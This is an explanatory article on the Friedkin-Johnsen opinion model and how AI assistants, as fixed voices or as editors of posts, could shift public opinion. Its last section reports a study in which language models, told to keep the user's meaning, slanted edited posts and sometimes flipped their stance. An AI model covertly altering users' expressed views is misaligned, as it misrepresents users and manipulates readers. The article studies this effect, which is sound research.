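# AI assistants and public opinion in the Friedkin-Johnsen model: how influence adds up and where to intervene

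## The Friedkin-Johnsen model and why it is applied to AI assistants

The Friedkin-Johnsen model describes mathematically how opinions in a group change as its members hear one another's views. Each person repeatedly averages what others say with a fixed view of their own, and the model gives the opinions at which this process settles. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen introduced it in 1990. Researchers now also use it to study what happens to public opinion when one AI system answers more than a billion people.

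At least two companies have audiences of about that size. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI had announced its first billion active users only on 31 July, less than four years after it launched ChatGPT, according to CTV News. Google's Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year earlier, according to Rijo's October article *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). AI Mode, which puts AI answers into Google's search engine, also had over a billion monthly users by July, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*.

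These figures shouldn't be added together, because many people use several of the products, and OpenAI reports weekly users while Google reports monthly users. They also include people who only want help with tasks such as spreadsheets, so they are only an upper limit on how many people ask about politics. Still, if just one in a hundred of OpenAI's users did so, that would be 12 million people a week.

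An assistant can affect public opinion in two stages. It may change the views of people who talk to it, and those people then talk to others who may never have used it. An experiment can measure the first stage by asking people for their views before and after a conversation. The second stage depends on who listens to whom, and how much, across a whole population, so researchers use models of opinion dynamics, which describe how opinions change through social influence.

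### Opinions as numbers

*Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), describes an opinion as a subjective view that comes from a person's perception and judgment, unlike a factual statement, which is true or false whoever holds it. Modellers have to represent such views as numbers. Some use only two values, for yes and no, which suits a referendum. Surveys often use more values. The European Social Survey, for instance, asks people to place themselves from 0 to 10 on whether European unification has "already gone too far" or "should go further". Theoretical models often allow any value from 0 to 1.

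On the 0 to 1 scale, 0 means fully against a proposal and 1 means fully in favour, so an answer of 7 on the European scale becomes 0.7. The number leaves out the reasoning behind an opinion, so an expert who sees strong arguments on both sides and a person who has never thought about the matter may both be at 0.5. People exchange opinions with an assistant as text, and Starnini and colleagues note that traditional models have largely not dealt with opinions in that form.

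*Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025) sets out a common framework in which people are the nodes of a network and each person's opinion is a number. An update rule determines how that number changes in response to the neighbours' numbers. Models differ mostly in the update rule.

### DeGroot's repeated averaging

The Friedkin-Johnsen rule modifies an older one in which people only average opinions. The social psychologist John French proposed a version in 1956, and the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a more general one in 1974. According to Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, French wanted to measure social power, meaning how far one person can steer a group, while DeGroot wanted a procedure for a panel of experts to merge their separate probability estimates into one.

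In DeGroot's model, person i gives each person j a weight W_ij, which is zero if i ignores j. People may give weight to themselves as well. Each person's weights add up to 1, so they divide a fixed amount of attention, and the table of all the weights is the influence matrix W. Write x_i(t) for the expressed opinion of person i in round t, that is, the view the person currently holds and voices. In the next round everyone takes the weighted average of what they have just heard:

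x_i(t+1) = Σ_j W_ij x_j(t)

The sign Σ_j means "add up over every person j".

Suppose three people are in a row, where the middle person hears both neighbours and the two at the ends hear only the middle one. In each round, everyone averages their own opinion equally with those they hear. If they start at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, they move to 0.30, 0.50 and 0.65 after one round and to about 0.44, 0.49 and 0.53 after three. They eventually agree at about 0.49. Proskurnikov and Tempo calculate how much each starting opinion counts in the final one, which is French's social power. In this network, it is two sevenths for each person at the ends and three sevenths for the one in the middle.

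The group reaches agreement because an average can never lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so the highest opinion cannot rise and the lowest cannot fall. If at least one person influences everybody, directly or through others, the highest and lowest opinions normally move closer together until they are equal. Two groups that listen only to their own members each reach a separate consensus.

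Repeated averaging does not always settle. Suppose two people hold opinions of 0.2 and 0.8, and each listens only to the other, giving no weight to their own current opinion. They will swap opinions every round forever. More generally, according to Proskurnikov and Tempo, averaging fails to settle if influence in a self-contained part of the network runs in cycles whose lengths are all multiples of some whole number above 1. This cannot happen if everyone gives at least a little weight to their own current opinion.

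The model's prediction of consensus is also its weakness. Whether a group reaches consensus depends only on who hears whom, and the size of the weights affects only how fast opinions settle and where they end up. In the model, a society in which everyone is linked by some chain of acquaintance, however faint, would eventually agree about everything. Real societies keep disagreeing, and the political psychologist Robert Abelson made this mismatch a central problem for the field in the 1960s.

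The weakness is worse when studying an assistant. A fully stubborn agent influences others but never changes its own opinion, which in DeGroot's model means that it gives all its weight to itself. If a group contains exactly one such agent, and everyone else hears it directly or through others, the whole group ends up with that agent's opinion. An assistant that always gave everyone the same answer would therefore convert the entire population, even if each person gave it only a thousandth of their attention. This result follows from the averaging rule, so it is not evidence about assistants.

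### Friedkin and Johnsen's change

Friedkin and Johnsen gave each person something to hold on to. Their update rule is

x_i(t+1) = λ_i s_i + (1 - λ_i) Σ_j W_ij x_j(t)

The sum on the right is DeGroot's average, unchanged. Two symbols are new. The innate opinion s_i is the view person i keeps returning to, and the stubbornness λ_i is the weight they give that view. The remaining weight, 1 - λ_i, goes to what they hear.

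Suppose someone has an innate opinion of 0.2 and a stubbornness of 0.5, and gives three quarters of their outside attention to a friend at 0.6 and one quarter to a colleague at 1.0. The weighted average of what they hear is 0.7, so their next expressed opinion is half of 0.2 plus half of 0.7, or 0.45. In the next round, the friend and the colleague may have changed their opinions, but the person's innate opinion is still 0.2 and still counts for half.

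The model reduces to DeGroot's if λ_i = 0 for everyone, because the innate opinions drop out, and person i is a fully stubborn agent if λ_i = 1. Most of the interesting cases have values between 0 and 1.

Friedkin and Johnsen usually took the innate opinion to be the opinion a person holds when the discussion starts, reasoning that earlier circumstances had formed it. Proskurnikov and Tempo distinguish the two, because a person's fixed view may also come from the media or another outside source. The distinction has little effect on the group's final opinions, as the formula for them will show, but it affects how we interpret s_i.

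The rule also has an interpretation in terms of costs. Suppose that a person dislikes two things, departing from their innate opinion and differing from the people they listen to, and that the discomfort grows with the square of the distance:

cost to person i = λ_i (x_i - s_i)² + (1 - λ_i) Σ_j W_ij (x_i - x_j)²

The update rule gives exactly the opinion that has the lowest cost for a person if everyone else's opinion stays the same. So people can fit the model without calculating an average, as long as they behave as if they were trading off being true to themselves against getting on with others.

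Authors define λ in opposite ways. Here it always means stubbornness, but in Proskurnikov and Tempo's tutorial, and in many other papers, λ_i is a person's susceptibility to influence, which is 1 minus their stubbornness. Someone with a λ of 0.3 takes 30 per cent of each new opinion from their innate view on the definition used here, and 70 per cent on the other. Even Proskurnikov and Tempo make a mistake with this at one point, writing that their model becomes DeGroot's when every λ is 0, which on their definition makes everyone fully stubborn. They give the correct value, 1, a few pages later. Authors also differ in how they use the word "stubborn", and some apply it to anyone who gives any weight at all to an innate opinion.

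### Two people who never quite agree

The smallest example shows most of the model's behaviour. Two people have innate opinions of 0.2 and 0.8, both have a stubbornness of 0.5, and each listens only to the other. They start by voicing their innate opinions.

| Round | Person 1 | Person 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.350 | 0.650 | 0.300 |
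| 3 | 0.425 | 0.575 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 0.388 | 0.613 | 0.225 |
| Equilibrium | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.200 |

In the first round the two opinions meet at 0.5. They then separate, because each person still gives half the weight to an innate opinion that has not moved. The opinions overshoot a little less each round and settle at 0.4 and 0.6. Another round then changes nothing, because half of 0.2 plus half of 0.6 is 0.4, and half of 0.8 plus half of 0.4 is 0.6. A set of opinions that another round would not change is called an equilibrium.

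Disagreement has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.2. For two people with equal stubbornness λ who listen only to each other, the final gap is the original gap multiplied by λ/(2 - λ). They keep about four fifths of their disagreement at λ = 0.9 and about a twentieth at λ = 0.1. Under DeGroot's rule the same pair would swap opinions forever, so even a slight attachment to an innate opinion makes them settle.

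### When opinions settle, and where

In larger groups, the process converges under a mild condition: each person has some stubbornness or is influenced, directly or through a chain of others, by someone who does. People who don't meet this condition follow DeGroot's rule among themselves, and that rule determines whether their opinions settle.

If everyone has some stubbornness, we can also bound how quickly opinions approach equilibrium. The largest distance between anyone's current opinion and their equilibrium opinion is multiplied by at most 1 - λ in each round, where λ is the stubbornness of the least stubborn person. In the example above, the distance halves each round, so person 1 is 0.2 away from equilibrium, then 0.1, then 0.05. If λ is 0.3 for everyone, the distance falls below one per cent of its initial value within thirteen rounds. A round has no fixed duration, so the model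 doesn't give the time in days. This is a real limitation when applying the model to AI assistants, because the equilibrium describes a population that has had time to adjust, and the assistants' makers replace them every few months.

To find the equilibrium for any number of people, collect the expressed opinions into a list x, the innate opinions into a list s, and the stubbornness values into a table Λ that has them along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. At equilibrium the opinions before and after an update are the same, so

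x* = Λs + (I - Λ)W x*

Moving all the terms with x* to one side and solving gives

x* = (I - (I - Λ)W)^-1 Λ s

where the exponent -1 stands for the matrix inverse, the counterpart of dividing. In words: each person's equilibrium opinion is a weighted average of everybody's innate opinions, and the weights depend only on how stubborn people are and on who listens to whom. The opinions people voiced at the start do not appear in the formula at all, provided that everyone is within reach of some stubbornness.

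A random walk that traces an opinion back to its origin shows where the weights come from. The walk starts at person i. With probability λ_i, it stops there and records that person's innate opinion. Otherwise, it moves to someone i listens to, choosing person j with probability W_ij, and repeats the process from there. The equilibrium opinion of person i is the average of the opinions recorded over many such walks. When people are stubborn, long walks are rare, so distant acquaintances have little influence.

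For the two people in the example, the weights are two thirds and one third. Person 1 ends at two thirds of 0.2 plus one third of 0.8, which is 0.4. Person 1's innate opinion counts for two thirds, even though their stubbornness is only a half, because they also influence the opinion they hear from person 2.

The formula is linear, so halving a change in someone's innate opinion halves its effect, and two changes made together have the sum of their separate effects. For example, if person 1's innate opinion rises by 0.3, from 0.2 to 0.5, person 1's equilibrium opinion rises by 0.2 and person 2's by 0.1. The average equilibrium opinion of a group is also a weighted sum of innate opinions, with one weight for each person. Friedkin proposed that weight as a measure of a person's influence on the group. When everyone is equally stubborn, it coincides with PageRank, the score that Google first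 used to rank web pages by the links between them. Google's original setting corresponds to a stubbornness of 0.15.

### Room for an outside voice

The Friedkin-Johnsen model can include an AI assistant without new mathematics. Proskurnikov and Tempo point out that the model can be rewritten as a DeGroot model by adding, for each person, a fully stubborn agent who repeats that person's innate opinion. A broadcaster or an assistant with a constant message is another fully stubborn agent, but one that many people hear. Proskurnikov and Tempo's tutorial also covers an older model by Taylor that includes such "communication sources".

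A four-person example in the tutorial shows that the Friedkin-Johnsen model differs greatly from plain averaging. Person 3 never changes opinion, and the other three all listen to person 3, one another and themselves. Rescaled to the 0 to 1 range, the starting opinions are 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1. Under DeGroot's rule, everyone ends at person 3's opinion, 0.8. If the other three have innate opinions equal to their starting ones and a stubbornness between about 0.2 and 0.3, they move much of the way toward 0.8 but don't reach it, and the equilibrium opinions are roughly 0.58, 0.68, 0.80 and 0.83.

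This allows an assistant's influence to fall anywhere between none and total, but it also makes the estimate depend heavily on λ, which nobody observes directly.

### What the model assumes

The results above rest on four assumptions, and some fit a conversation with an assistant worse than they fit a conversation with a neighbour.

- Innate opinions are fixed. People can voice something different under influence, but if the influence stopped they would drift back to the same s_i. The model has no place for a person whom an argument has persuaded for good, unless the modeller changes s_i by hand.
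- The weights are fixed. W and the stubbornness values stay the same from round to round, so nobody comes to trust a source more because it has been useful, or less because it has been wrong. A source also has the same weight whatever it says.
- An opinion is a single number. Extensions exist that follow several topics at once, but the basic model treats each question separately and ignores the reasons people have for their answers.
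- Influence works only by averaging. People always move towards what they hear, and the further away it is, the further they move. Starnini and colleagues review models with other mechanisms, among them distancing, in which people move away from views they reject, and similarity bias, in which they give more weight to those who already think much as they do.

The model also assumes that nobody joins or leaves the group and that all members update at the same moment, but these two simplifications do less harm. Shirzadi and colleagues warn that the timing of updates can change the outcome in opinion models generally. In this model, timing changes how opinions develop but not where they settle, as long as everyone has some stubbornness and keeps updating. If the two people in the example take turns, they still end at 0.4 and 0.6.

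Friedkin, Johnsen and others have compared the model with small and medium-sized groups in experiments, but no member of these groups talks privately to everyone at once. The simplest way to model one is to keep all four assumptions and include an extra participant who influences everyone and whose opinion never changes.

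## The assistant as one fixed voice that everyone hears

Let the assistant be this extra participant, a fully stubborn agent with a position a, the opinion that its answers support on a question. Each person divides their outside attention between other people and the assistant, and the assistant's share is the person's reliance, β. If stubbornness and reliance are the same for everyone, the equilibrium opinions satisfy

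x_i = λ s_i + (1 - λ)[(1 - β) Σ_j W_ij x_j + β a]

The reference population has a stubbornness of 0.3, an average innate opinion of 0.4 and a reliance of 0.05, and the assistant's opinion is 0.6. These numbers are illustrative, and only persuasion experiments can show how large β is. In each round, each person takes 30 per cent of their new opinion from their innate one, 66.5 per cent from other people and 3.5 per cent from the assistant.

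### The assistant's pull

That 3.5 per cent understates the assistant's influence, because the other people have been listening to it too. The better measure is its pull, q, the weight of the assistant's position in a person's equilibrium opinion.

The weights in an equilibrium don't depend on what the opinions are, so we can find the pull by picking convenient opinions. Set every innate opinion to 0 and the assistant's position to 1. Each person's equilibrium opinion is then equal to the assistant's pull on them:

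q_i = (1 - λ)[(1 - β) Σ_j W_ij q_j + β]

Now try the same value q for everyone. Each person's weights add up to 1, so the average of the q's they hear is q, whoever they listen to, and W drops out:

q = (1 - λ)(1 - β)q + (1 - λ)β

Moving the terms with q to one side gives q[1 - (1 - λ)(1 - β)] = (1 - λ)β. The square bracket multiplies out to λ + (1 - λ)β, so

q = (1 - λ)β / (λ + (1 - λ)β)

There is only one equilibrium, so this solution must be it. In the reference population, q is 0.035/0.335, or about 0.104, which is about three times the assistant's share of a single update.

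The network has no effect on how much the assistant influences each person, so its influence is the same on someone with one friend as on someone with a thousand. The random walk that traces an opinion back to its origin shows why. At each person, the walk ends at that person's innate opinion with probability 0.3, ends at the assistant with probability 0.035, and otherwise moves on to someone else. These probabilities are the same for everyone, so the route doesn't affect the walk's chance of ending at the assistant.

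The equation can also be rearranged into a Friedkin-Johnsen model that has no assistant but the same equilibrium. In this model, everyone has a stubbornness of λ + (1 - λ)β, here 0.335, and each innate opinion is shifted a fraction q of the way towards a. Out, Tu and colleagues (2024) make the same rearrangement for news media in *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model*.

### From one person to the average

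The average opinion needs one more assumption. Averaging the equilibrium equation over all n people produces the term (1/n) Σ_i Σ_j W_ij x_j, in which each person's opinion counts as often as others listen to it. If influence given and received balance, so that the weights others give each person also add up to 1, this term is just the average opinion. (Mathematicians call such a W doubly stochastic.) Then

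average x = (1 - q) × average s + q a

and the assistant shifts the average by q(a - average s). In the reference population, that is 0.104 × 0.2, or about 0.021, which takes the average from 0.400 to 0.421.

Without balance, the pull is the same but the shift can change sign. Suppose everyone listens to a small circle of commentators, who have innate opinions of 0.9 and listen only to one another. The public's average innate opinion is still 0.4, but the commentators raise its average expressed opinion to about 0.75. An assistant at 0.6 then lowers the expressed average to about 0.72, even though 0.6 is well above the public's average innate opinion.

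In the balanced case, the average rises gradually, from 0.400 to 0.407 in the first round, then to 0.412 and 0.415, and gets within 0.001 of its final value after eight rounds. Each round moves the average 66.5 per cent as far as the previous one, so the total movement is 0.007 × (1 + 0.665 + 0.665² + ...) = 0.007/0.335, or about 0.021.

The tripling comes from other people, not from repeated use. Suppose only one person uses the assistant, and the average opinion of the people around them stays at 0.4. If this person gives no weight to their own last opinion, they move by 0.007 and then stop, however often they ask, because each update starts again from the same innate opinion. The other 0.014 appears only when the people around them also use the assistant. For the same reason, abstaining gives little protection. If everyone else uses the assistant, someone who never does still feels a pull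 of 0.7 × 0.104, or 0.073, about 70 per cent of what users feel.

### How stubbornness sets the scale

The formula is easier to read as odds. The weight of the assistant's position divided by the total weight of the innate opinions is β(1 - λ)/λ. These odds are proportional to reliance (β), and stubbornness (λ) determines how much the network multiplies that reliance. The table gives the assistant's pull for several combinations of the two.

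| Stubbornness λ | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.310 | 0.643 |
| 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.104 | 0.318 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.048 | 0.167 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.022 |

At a reliance of 0.05, the pull is more than fifty times as large at the top of the table as at the bottom. An estimate of the assistant's influence is therefore only as accurate as the estimate of λ, which is harder to measure than reliance.

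If λ is 0, the formula gives q = 1 for any reliance above zero, and everyone ends at the assistant's position, a, as in the DeGroot model. The distance to a is multiplied by 1 - β each round, so at a reliance of 0.05 it halves about every fourteen rounds.

An ordinary stubborn person would need far longer than an assistant to draw a population toward their opinion. Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, calculate how fast a population with no other anchor approaches the opinion of its one stubborn member. If everybody listens equally to everybody else, the number of rounds grows in proportion to the size of the population. With a million people it is of the order of a million rounds, because the stubborn person gets only a millionth of each listener's attention. An equally stubborn assistant with a reliance of 0.05 needs about twenty rounds, whatever the size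 of the population, because it gets a twentieth of each person's attention.

### When people differ

Because real people differ in both stubbornness and reliance, the chance that the random walk ends at the assistant depends on where the walk is, so the network matters again. Ghaderi and Srikant compare this general case to an electrical circuit in which stubborn agents are batteries, ties between people are wires, and each person's opinion is the voltage at their point.

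If everyone listens equally to the whole population, the average pull can be worked out by hand. It is P/(L + P), where L is the average stubbornness and P is the average of (1 - λ_i)β_i, the assistant's share of each person's update. This is the earlier formula with averages in place of the common values. P is larger when the people who rely most on the assistant are also the least stubborn.

For example, suppose half the population has a stubbornness of 0.1 and the other half 0.5, while half has a reliance of 0.09 and the other half 0.01. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.05. If the two traits are unrelated, the average pull is 0.104, as before. If the heavy users are the less stubborn half, it rises to 0.125, which is about half again as large as the 0.083 that results if they are the more stubborn half. Surveys that measure the two traits on different people would not reveal this correlation.

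The assistant's pull also depends on whether heavy users mix with light ones. If everyone has a stubbornness of 0.3 but heavy and light users listen only to their own group, the average pull drops slightly, to 0.098, and becomes very unequal, at 0.174 for heavy users and 0.023 for light ones.

In *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010) model people who meet in pairs at random, some of whom are stubborn agents such as media sources or parties. They prove that in large networks through which opinions travel quickly, the stubborn agents have about the same influence on almost everyone, provided that links to them are a very small part of the network. The reference population doesn't meet this condition. Every innate opinion in the Friedkin-Johnsen model acts as a stubborn agent, and a third of all influence in this population comes from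 stubborn agents. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect such differences to disappear here.

Reliance and stubbornness may also change as opinions do. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) is mainly about bias in posts that AI has edited, but it includes a model in which people become less stubborn as their peers' opinions move away from their own innate opinions, and less likely to use AI as they become more opinionated. If people with strong opinions also tend to be more stubborn, the second tendency would make the less stubborn people the heavier users, and the assistant's pull is larger in that case.

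### Several assistants

The same equation covers competing assistants if β is the sum of people's reliance on each of them and a is the average of the assistants' positions, weighted by reliance. Proskurnikov and Tempo use this reduction for Taylor's model of mass media.

Suppose the reference population relies on three assistants, with positions of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 and reliance of 0.030, 0.015 and 0.005. Total reliance is still 0.05 and the weighted position is 0.54, so the average opinion settles at about 0.415 instead of 0.421. The least relied-on assistant is the only one below the public's average, and it makes little difference.

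Competition helps only if it changes that weighted position. A second assistant that takes half of users' reliance on the first and also supports 0.6 changes nothing. If it supports 0.2 instead, the two cancel and the average stays at 0.4. If it supports 0.6 and adds its own reliance of 0.05, which replaces some conversation with other people, the pull rises to 0.189 and the average to 0.438.

### What research on outside sources adds

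In 2013, Ercan Yildiz and colleagues published a study of stubborn agents in the voter model, where an opinion is simply yes or no and people copy a randomly chosen neighbour. With stubborn agents on both sides, individuals keep switching forever, but the probability that a person says yes converges to a long-run value, which corresponds to x_i. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise find that opinions keep fluctuating while their expected values converge. The equilibrium may therefore be a better guide to averages over time than to what a person thinks on a given day. According to *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents*, many opinion models share this type of equilibrium, so the fixed-voice result doesn't depend on the exact Friedkin-Johnsen rule.

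The closest precedent for the assistant is the work of Out and colleagues, who add two opposed media sources to the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Each person follows exactly one of them. One source has a position a fraction γ above the average innate opinion, the other is the same fraction below it, and a share α of people follow the higher one. Innate opinions have a weight of 1, as does each of a person's d contacts, and the source has b times the weight of all these together. (They write β for b, but it isn't quite the reliance defined above.)

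Their main theorem puts upper and lower bounds on the sum of equilibrium opinions, using the smallest and largest number of contacts that anyone has. If everyone has the same number, the bounds meet and the result is exact:

average x = average s × [1 + γ(2α - 1)q], where q = b(d + 1)/(b(d + 1) + 1)

This q is the assistant's pull in their notation. If everyone follows the higher source, α is 1 and the shift is again q(a - average s).

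The bounds are much less informative when people have very different numbers of contacts. If some people have one contact and others 999, with b = 0.01, γ = 0.5 and everyone following the higher source, the theorem guarantees only that the average ends between about 0.09 and 15.7 times its original value. This range excludes almost nothing, so the support for applying the formula to real networks comes from simulations. Out and colleagues ran them on a Facebook network of 4,039 people and a Wikipedia network of 7,115, and the results stayed close to the formula for networks where everyone has the same number of contacts.

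However, their weights make people very easy to influence. The average person in the Facebook network has about 44 contacts, so their innate opinion has a weight of 1 in 45, a stubbornness of about 0.02. With b = 0.05, the pull would be 0.69, compared with 0.104 in the reference population, even though the source has only about 5 per cent of the weight in each update. The size of the effect depends on whether an innate opinion really counts for less in someone with more friends, which is an empirical question.

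Out and colleagues also let the process repeat. At the end of each period, people adopt their equilibrium opinions as their new innate ones, and each source moves to stay the same fraction above or below the new average. If one source has more followers, the average keeps moving towards that source's extreme. With the reference population's numbers, a single source that starts at 0.6 reaches 1 after about ten periods, when the average is about 0.67. In simulations where everyone had the same number of contacts, an advantage of one follower was enough to cause a slow runaway.

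This result assumes that people's innate opinions shift toward the opinions they express, so the source's influence compounds, and that the source keeps moving ahead of them. If only the first assumption holds and the source stays at 0.6, the average opinion reaches about 0.53 after ten periods and never passes 0.6. So a fixed voice can eventually win over somewhat stubborn people if their innate opinions shift, but it can't move them past its own position.

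By contrast, Out and colleagues prove that a source that updates its opinion like everyone else can raise the sum of opinions by a factor of at most 1 + (1 + γ)/n, an increase of less than 0.04 per cent for the Facebook network with γ = 0.5. In their model the sum of equilibrium opinions always equals the sum of innate opinions, so such a source adds only its own innate opinion to the total. Its audience also has far more influence on it than the reverse. The assistant's power in this model therefore depends on its opinion staying fixed.

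### Effects on disagreement

A shift in the average opinion doesn't necessarily bring people closer together. Out and colleagues leave the effect of outside sources on polarisation to future work, but we can calculate it for simple cases with the fixed-voice equation.

Suppose the reference population consists of two equal camps with average innate opinions of 0.1 and 0.7, and people give 90 per cent of the attention they pay to others to their own camp. Without an assistant, the gap between the camps settles at 0.409. With one assistant for everybody, it narrows to 0.385, whatever the assistant's opinion, because both camps shift some attention from like-minded people to a source they share. If people listened only to the opposite camp, adding the assistant would slightly widen the gap, from 0.106 to 0.108, because it would take attention away from the conversations that had been bringing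 the camps together.

When each camp has its own assistant, the effect on the gap between the camps depends on how far apart the assistants are. Compared with having no assistants, the gap grows if they differ by more than about 0.33 and shrinks if they differ by less, even if both are partisan. For example, if the assistants' positions are 0.1 and 0.9, and each camp uses the one nearer its own side, the gap grows to 0.444.

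### The same equation for a broadcaster

Nothing in the equation is specific to AI. A television channel with a position of 0.6 and 5 per cent of everyone's outside attention would have the same pull of 0.104 and shift the average by the same 0.021. Assistants can be more powerful than broadcasters only if they have different values of a and β or break the model's assumptions.

The 0.021 figure assumes that the assistant replaces conversations with other people. If it instead replaces a broadcaster at 0.55 that people relied on just as much, the average changes by only 0.104 × 0.05, or about 0.005. If the broadcaster was already at 0.6, the average does not change. To estimate the effect of assistants on public opinion, one has to know which sources people would otherwise have used.

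A fixed position probably describes a broadcaster better than an assistant. Everyone who watches a programme, including critics, sees the same thing. Out and colleagues conclude from their result on fixed sources that the media need public scrutiny and peer pressure. An assistant answers each person separately and in private, so outsiders can only estimate its position by asking it many questions, and it may not have a single position. In *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026) raise a related objection to models like Out and colleagues', which treat a platform as static or external to opinion formation. Platforms that learn from their users' behaviour keep changing in response to the opinions they have influenced.

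## Assistants that rewrite or explain what people say to each other

An assistant can also affect opinion without taking part in a conversation. Many people draft a post and have a language model polish it, or read someone else's post alongside an AI explanation of it. In both cases, the reader gets an altered version of the writer's opinion. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Stratis Tsirtsis, Kaivalya Rawal and three colleagues measure how much language models alter the opinions expressed in text they edit, then add this effect to the Friedkin-Johnsen model.

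### What editing does to a post

The study used two collections of texts written by people and labelled as for or against a topic. One holds single sentences from the web on eight topics, such as gun control and nuclear energy. The other holds Twitter posts on six, such as feminism and atheism. Abortion is in both, for 13 topics in total. Nine models either drafted a post from a sentence or improved an existing post, with requests such as "Make the following post more engaging". Their standing instruction was to keep "the user's voice and meaning". Eight of the models are open-weight, which means anyone can download them, and the ninth is OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

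Tsirtsis and colleagues scored texts from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. For each topic, they computed the average embedding of the human texts on each side. A new text scores higher the closer it is to the "in favour" average. They combined five such classifiers and gave more weight to the accurate ones. The combined score put about 87 per cent of the human Twitter posts and 90 per cent of the web sentences on the correct side of 0.5. The bias of an edit is the score of the edited text minus the score of the original.

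When Google's Gemma 3 12B improved Twitter posts, it shifted them towards "in favour" on five of the six topics and against the sixth, atheism. The other models mostly shifted posts in the same directions, though the bias was not statistically significant for a few combinations of model and topic. The team's own summary, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions the edits favoured, and the death penalty among those they disfavoured.

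These results leave out edits that moved a post to the other side of 0.5, on the grounds that a user would be unlikely to publish them. Such edits were common for some models. The table gives the percentage of Twitter posts that crossed 0.5 in each direction, out of those that started on each side.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, against to in favour | Gemma 3 12B, in favour to against | gpt-5.6-luna, against to in favour | gpt-5.6-luna, in favour to against |
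|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 0.6 |
| Abortion | 16.6 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| Atheism | 1.3 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

The OpenAI model flipped far fewer posts, and on atheism its flips leaned slightly the other way. So the direction of the bias is fairly consistent across models, but its size varies.

The score also picks up changes of style, which is another reason I would trust the direction of the measured bias more than its exact size. In one of the paper's examples, a joke about perhaps becoming a vicar fell from 0.23 to 0.06 on atheism because the edited version asked for prayers, although neither version argues about atheism. To check that the score responds to real slant, Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma to support conservative or liberal views, more or less strongly, and the bias moved as expected. But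 this check can't show that a perfectly faithful edit would have a bias of exactly zero.

Other evidence supports the finding that instructions to preserve meaning don't work well. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared students' own revisions of 86 essays from 2021, before ChatGPT, with revisions of the same essays by three language models. The models changed the meaning more than the students did, and in a common direction, even when asked only to correct the grammar.

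A model's stated opinions only roughly predict how it will edit. Tsirtsis and colleagues had models complete a statement beginning "I believe that" on each topic, and compared these opinions with the models' editing biases. The correlation was 0.41, so stated opinions account for about a sixth of the variation in bias. On atheism, the models' statements were favourable but their edits tended to go against it. An auditor who only questions an assistant could therefore get the direction of its influence wrong.

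### Why an editor is equivalent to a fixed voice

In the model, x_j is the opinion that person j holds and means to express, and f(x_j) is the opinion that readers perceive. People then average the perceived opinions:

x_i(t+1) = λ_i s_i + (1 - λ_i) Σ_j W_ij f(x_j(t))

For the theory, the paper assumes that everyone's posts go through the same linear edit,

f(x) = m x + (1 - m)ν

where m is between 0 and 1. The neutral point ν is the one opinion that the edit leaves alone, and every other opinion moves a fraction 1 - m of the way towards it. With m = 0.95 and ν = 0.6, readers perceive a post at 0.2 as 0.22 and a post at 0.8 as 0.79.

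Now put this f into the update rule. Each person's weights add up to 1, so the constant part comes out of the sum, and at equilibrium

x_i = λ_i s_i + (1 - λ_i)[m Σ_j W_ij x_j + (1 - m)ν]

This is the fixed-voice equation with β = 1 - m and a = ν. An editor that moves every post 5 per cent of the way to 0.6 has the same effect on the reference population as an assistant at 0.6 that gets 5 per cent of everyone's outside attention. The pull is again 0.104, and the average opinion rises from 0.400 to 0.421. Tsirtsis and colleagues call the AI an "invisible neighbor" because it acts like one more contact, always at ν, whom everybody hears without knowing it.

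The equations match, but three things about the situation differ.

- The assistant's position is harder to find out, because ν describes what its edits do and not what it answers when asked.
- Public posts overstate the change in opinion. In the example, people hold an average opinion of 0.421, but their edited posts average 0.430.
- Refusing to use the tool gives no protection. Someone who never talks to a fixed voice feels about 70 per cent of the pull that its users feel. Someone who never has their posts edited still reads everyone else's edited posts, so they feel all of it.

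The last point applies only to tools for writers. A tool that explains posts, such as the Grok feature on X that the paper audits separately, affects what its user reads. The reliance that matters is then the reader's, as with a fixed voice, and a person who avoids the tool is back at 70 per cent.

### The three propositions

The paper's first proposition is that opinions under a linear edit always settle at a single equilibrium. Each round multiplies their distance from it by at most m(1 - λ), compared with 1 - λ without editing, so they settle slightly faster.

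The second gives the change in everyone's equilibrium opinion. If x* is the equilibrium without AI, the change is

(1 - m)(I - m(I - Λ)W)^-1 (I - Λ)[ν1 - Wx*]

where 1 is a list of ones. The square bracket holds, for each person, the gap between the neutral point and what that person would otherwise hear. Stubbornness and the strength of the edit scale this gap down, and the inverse adds the effects that arrive through other people.

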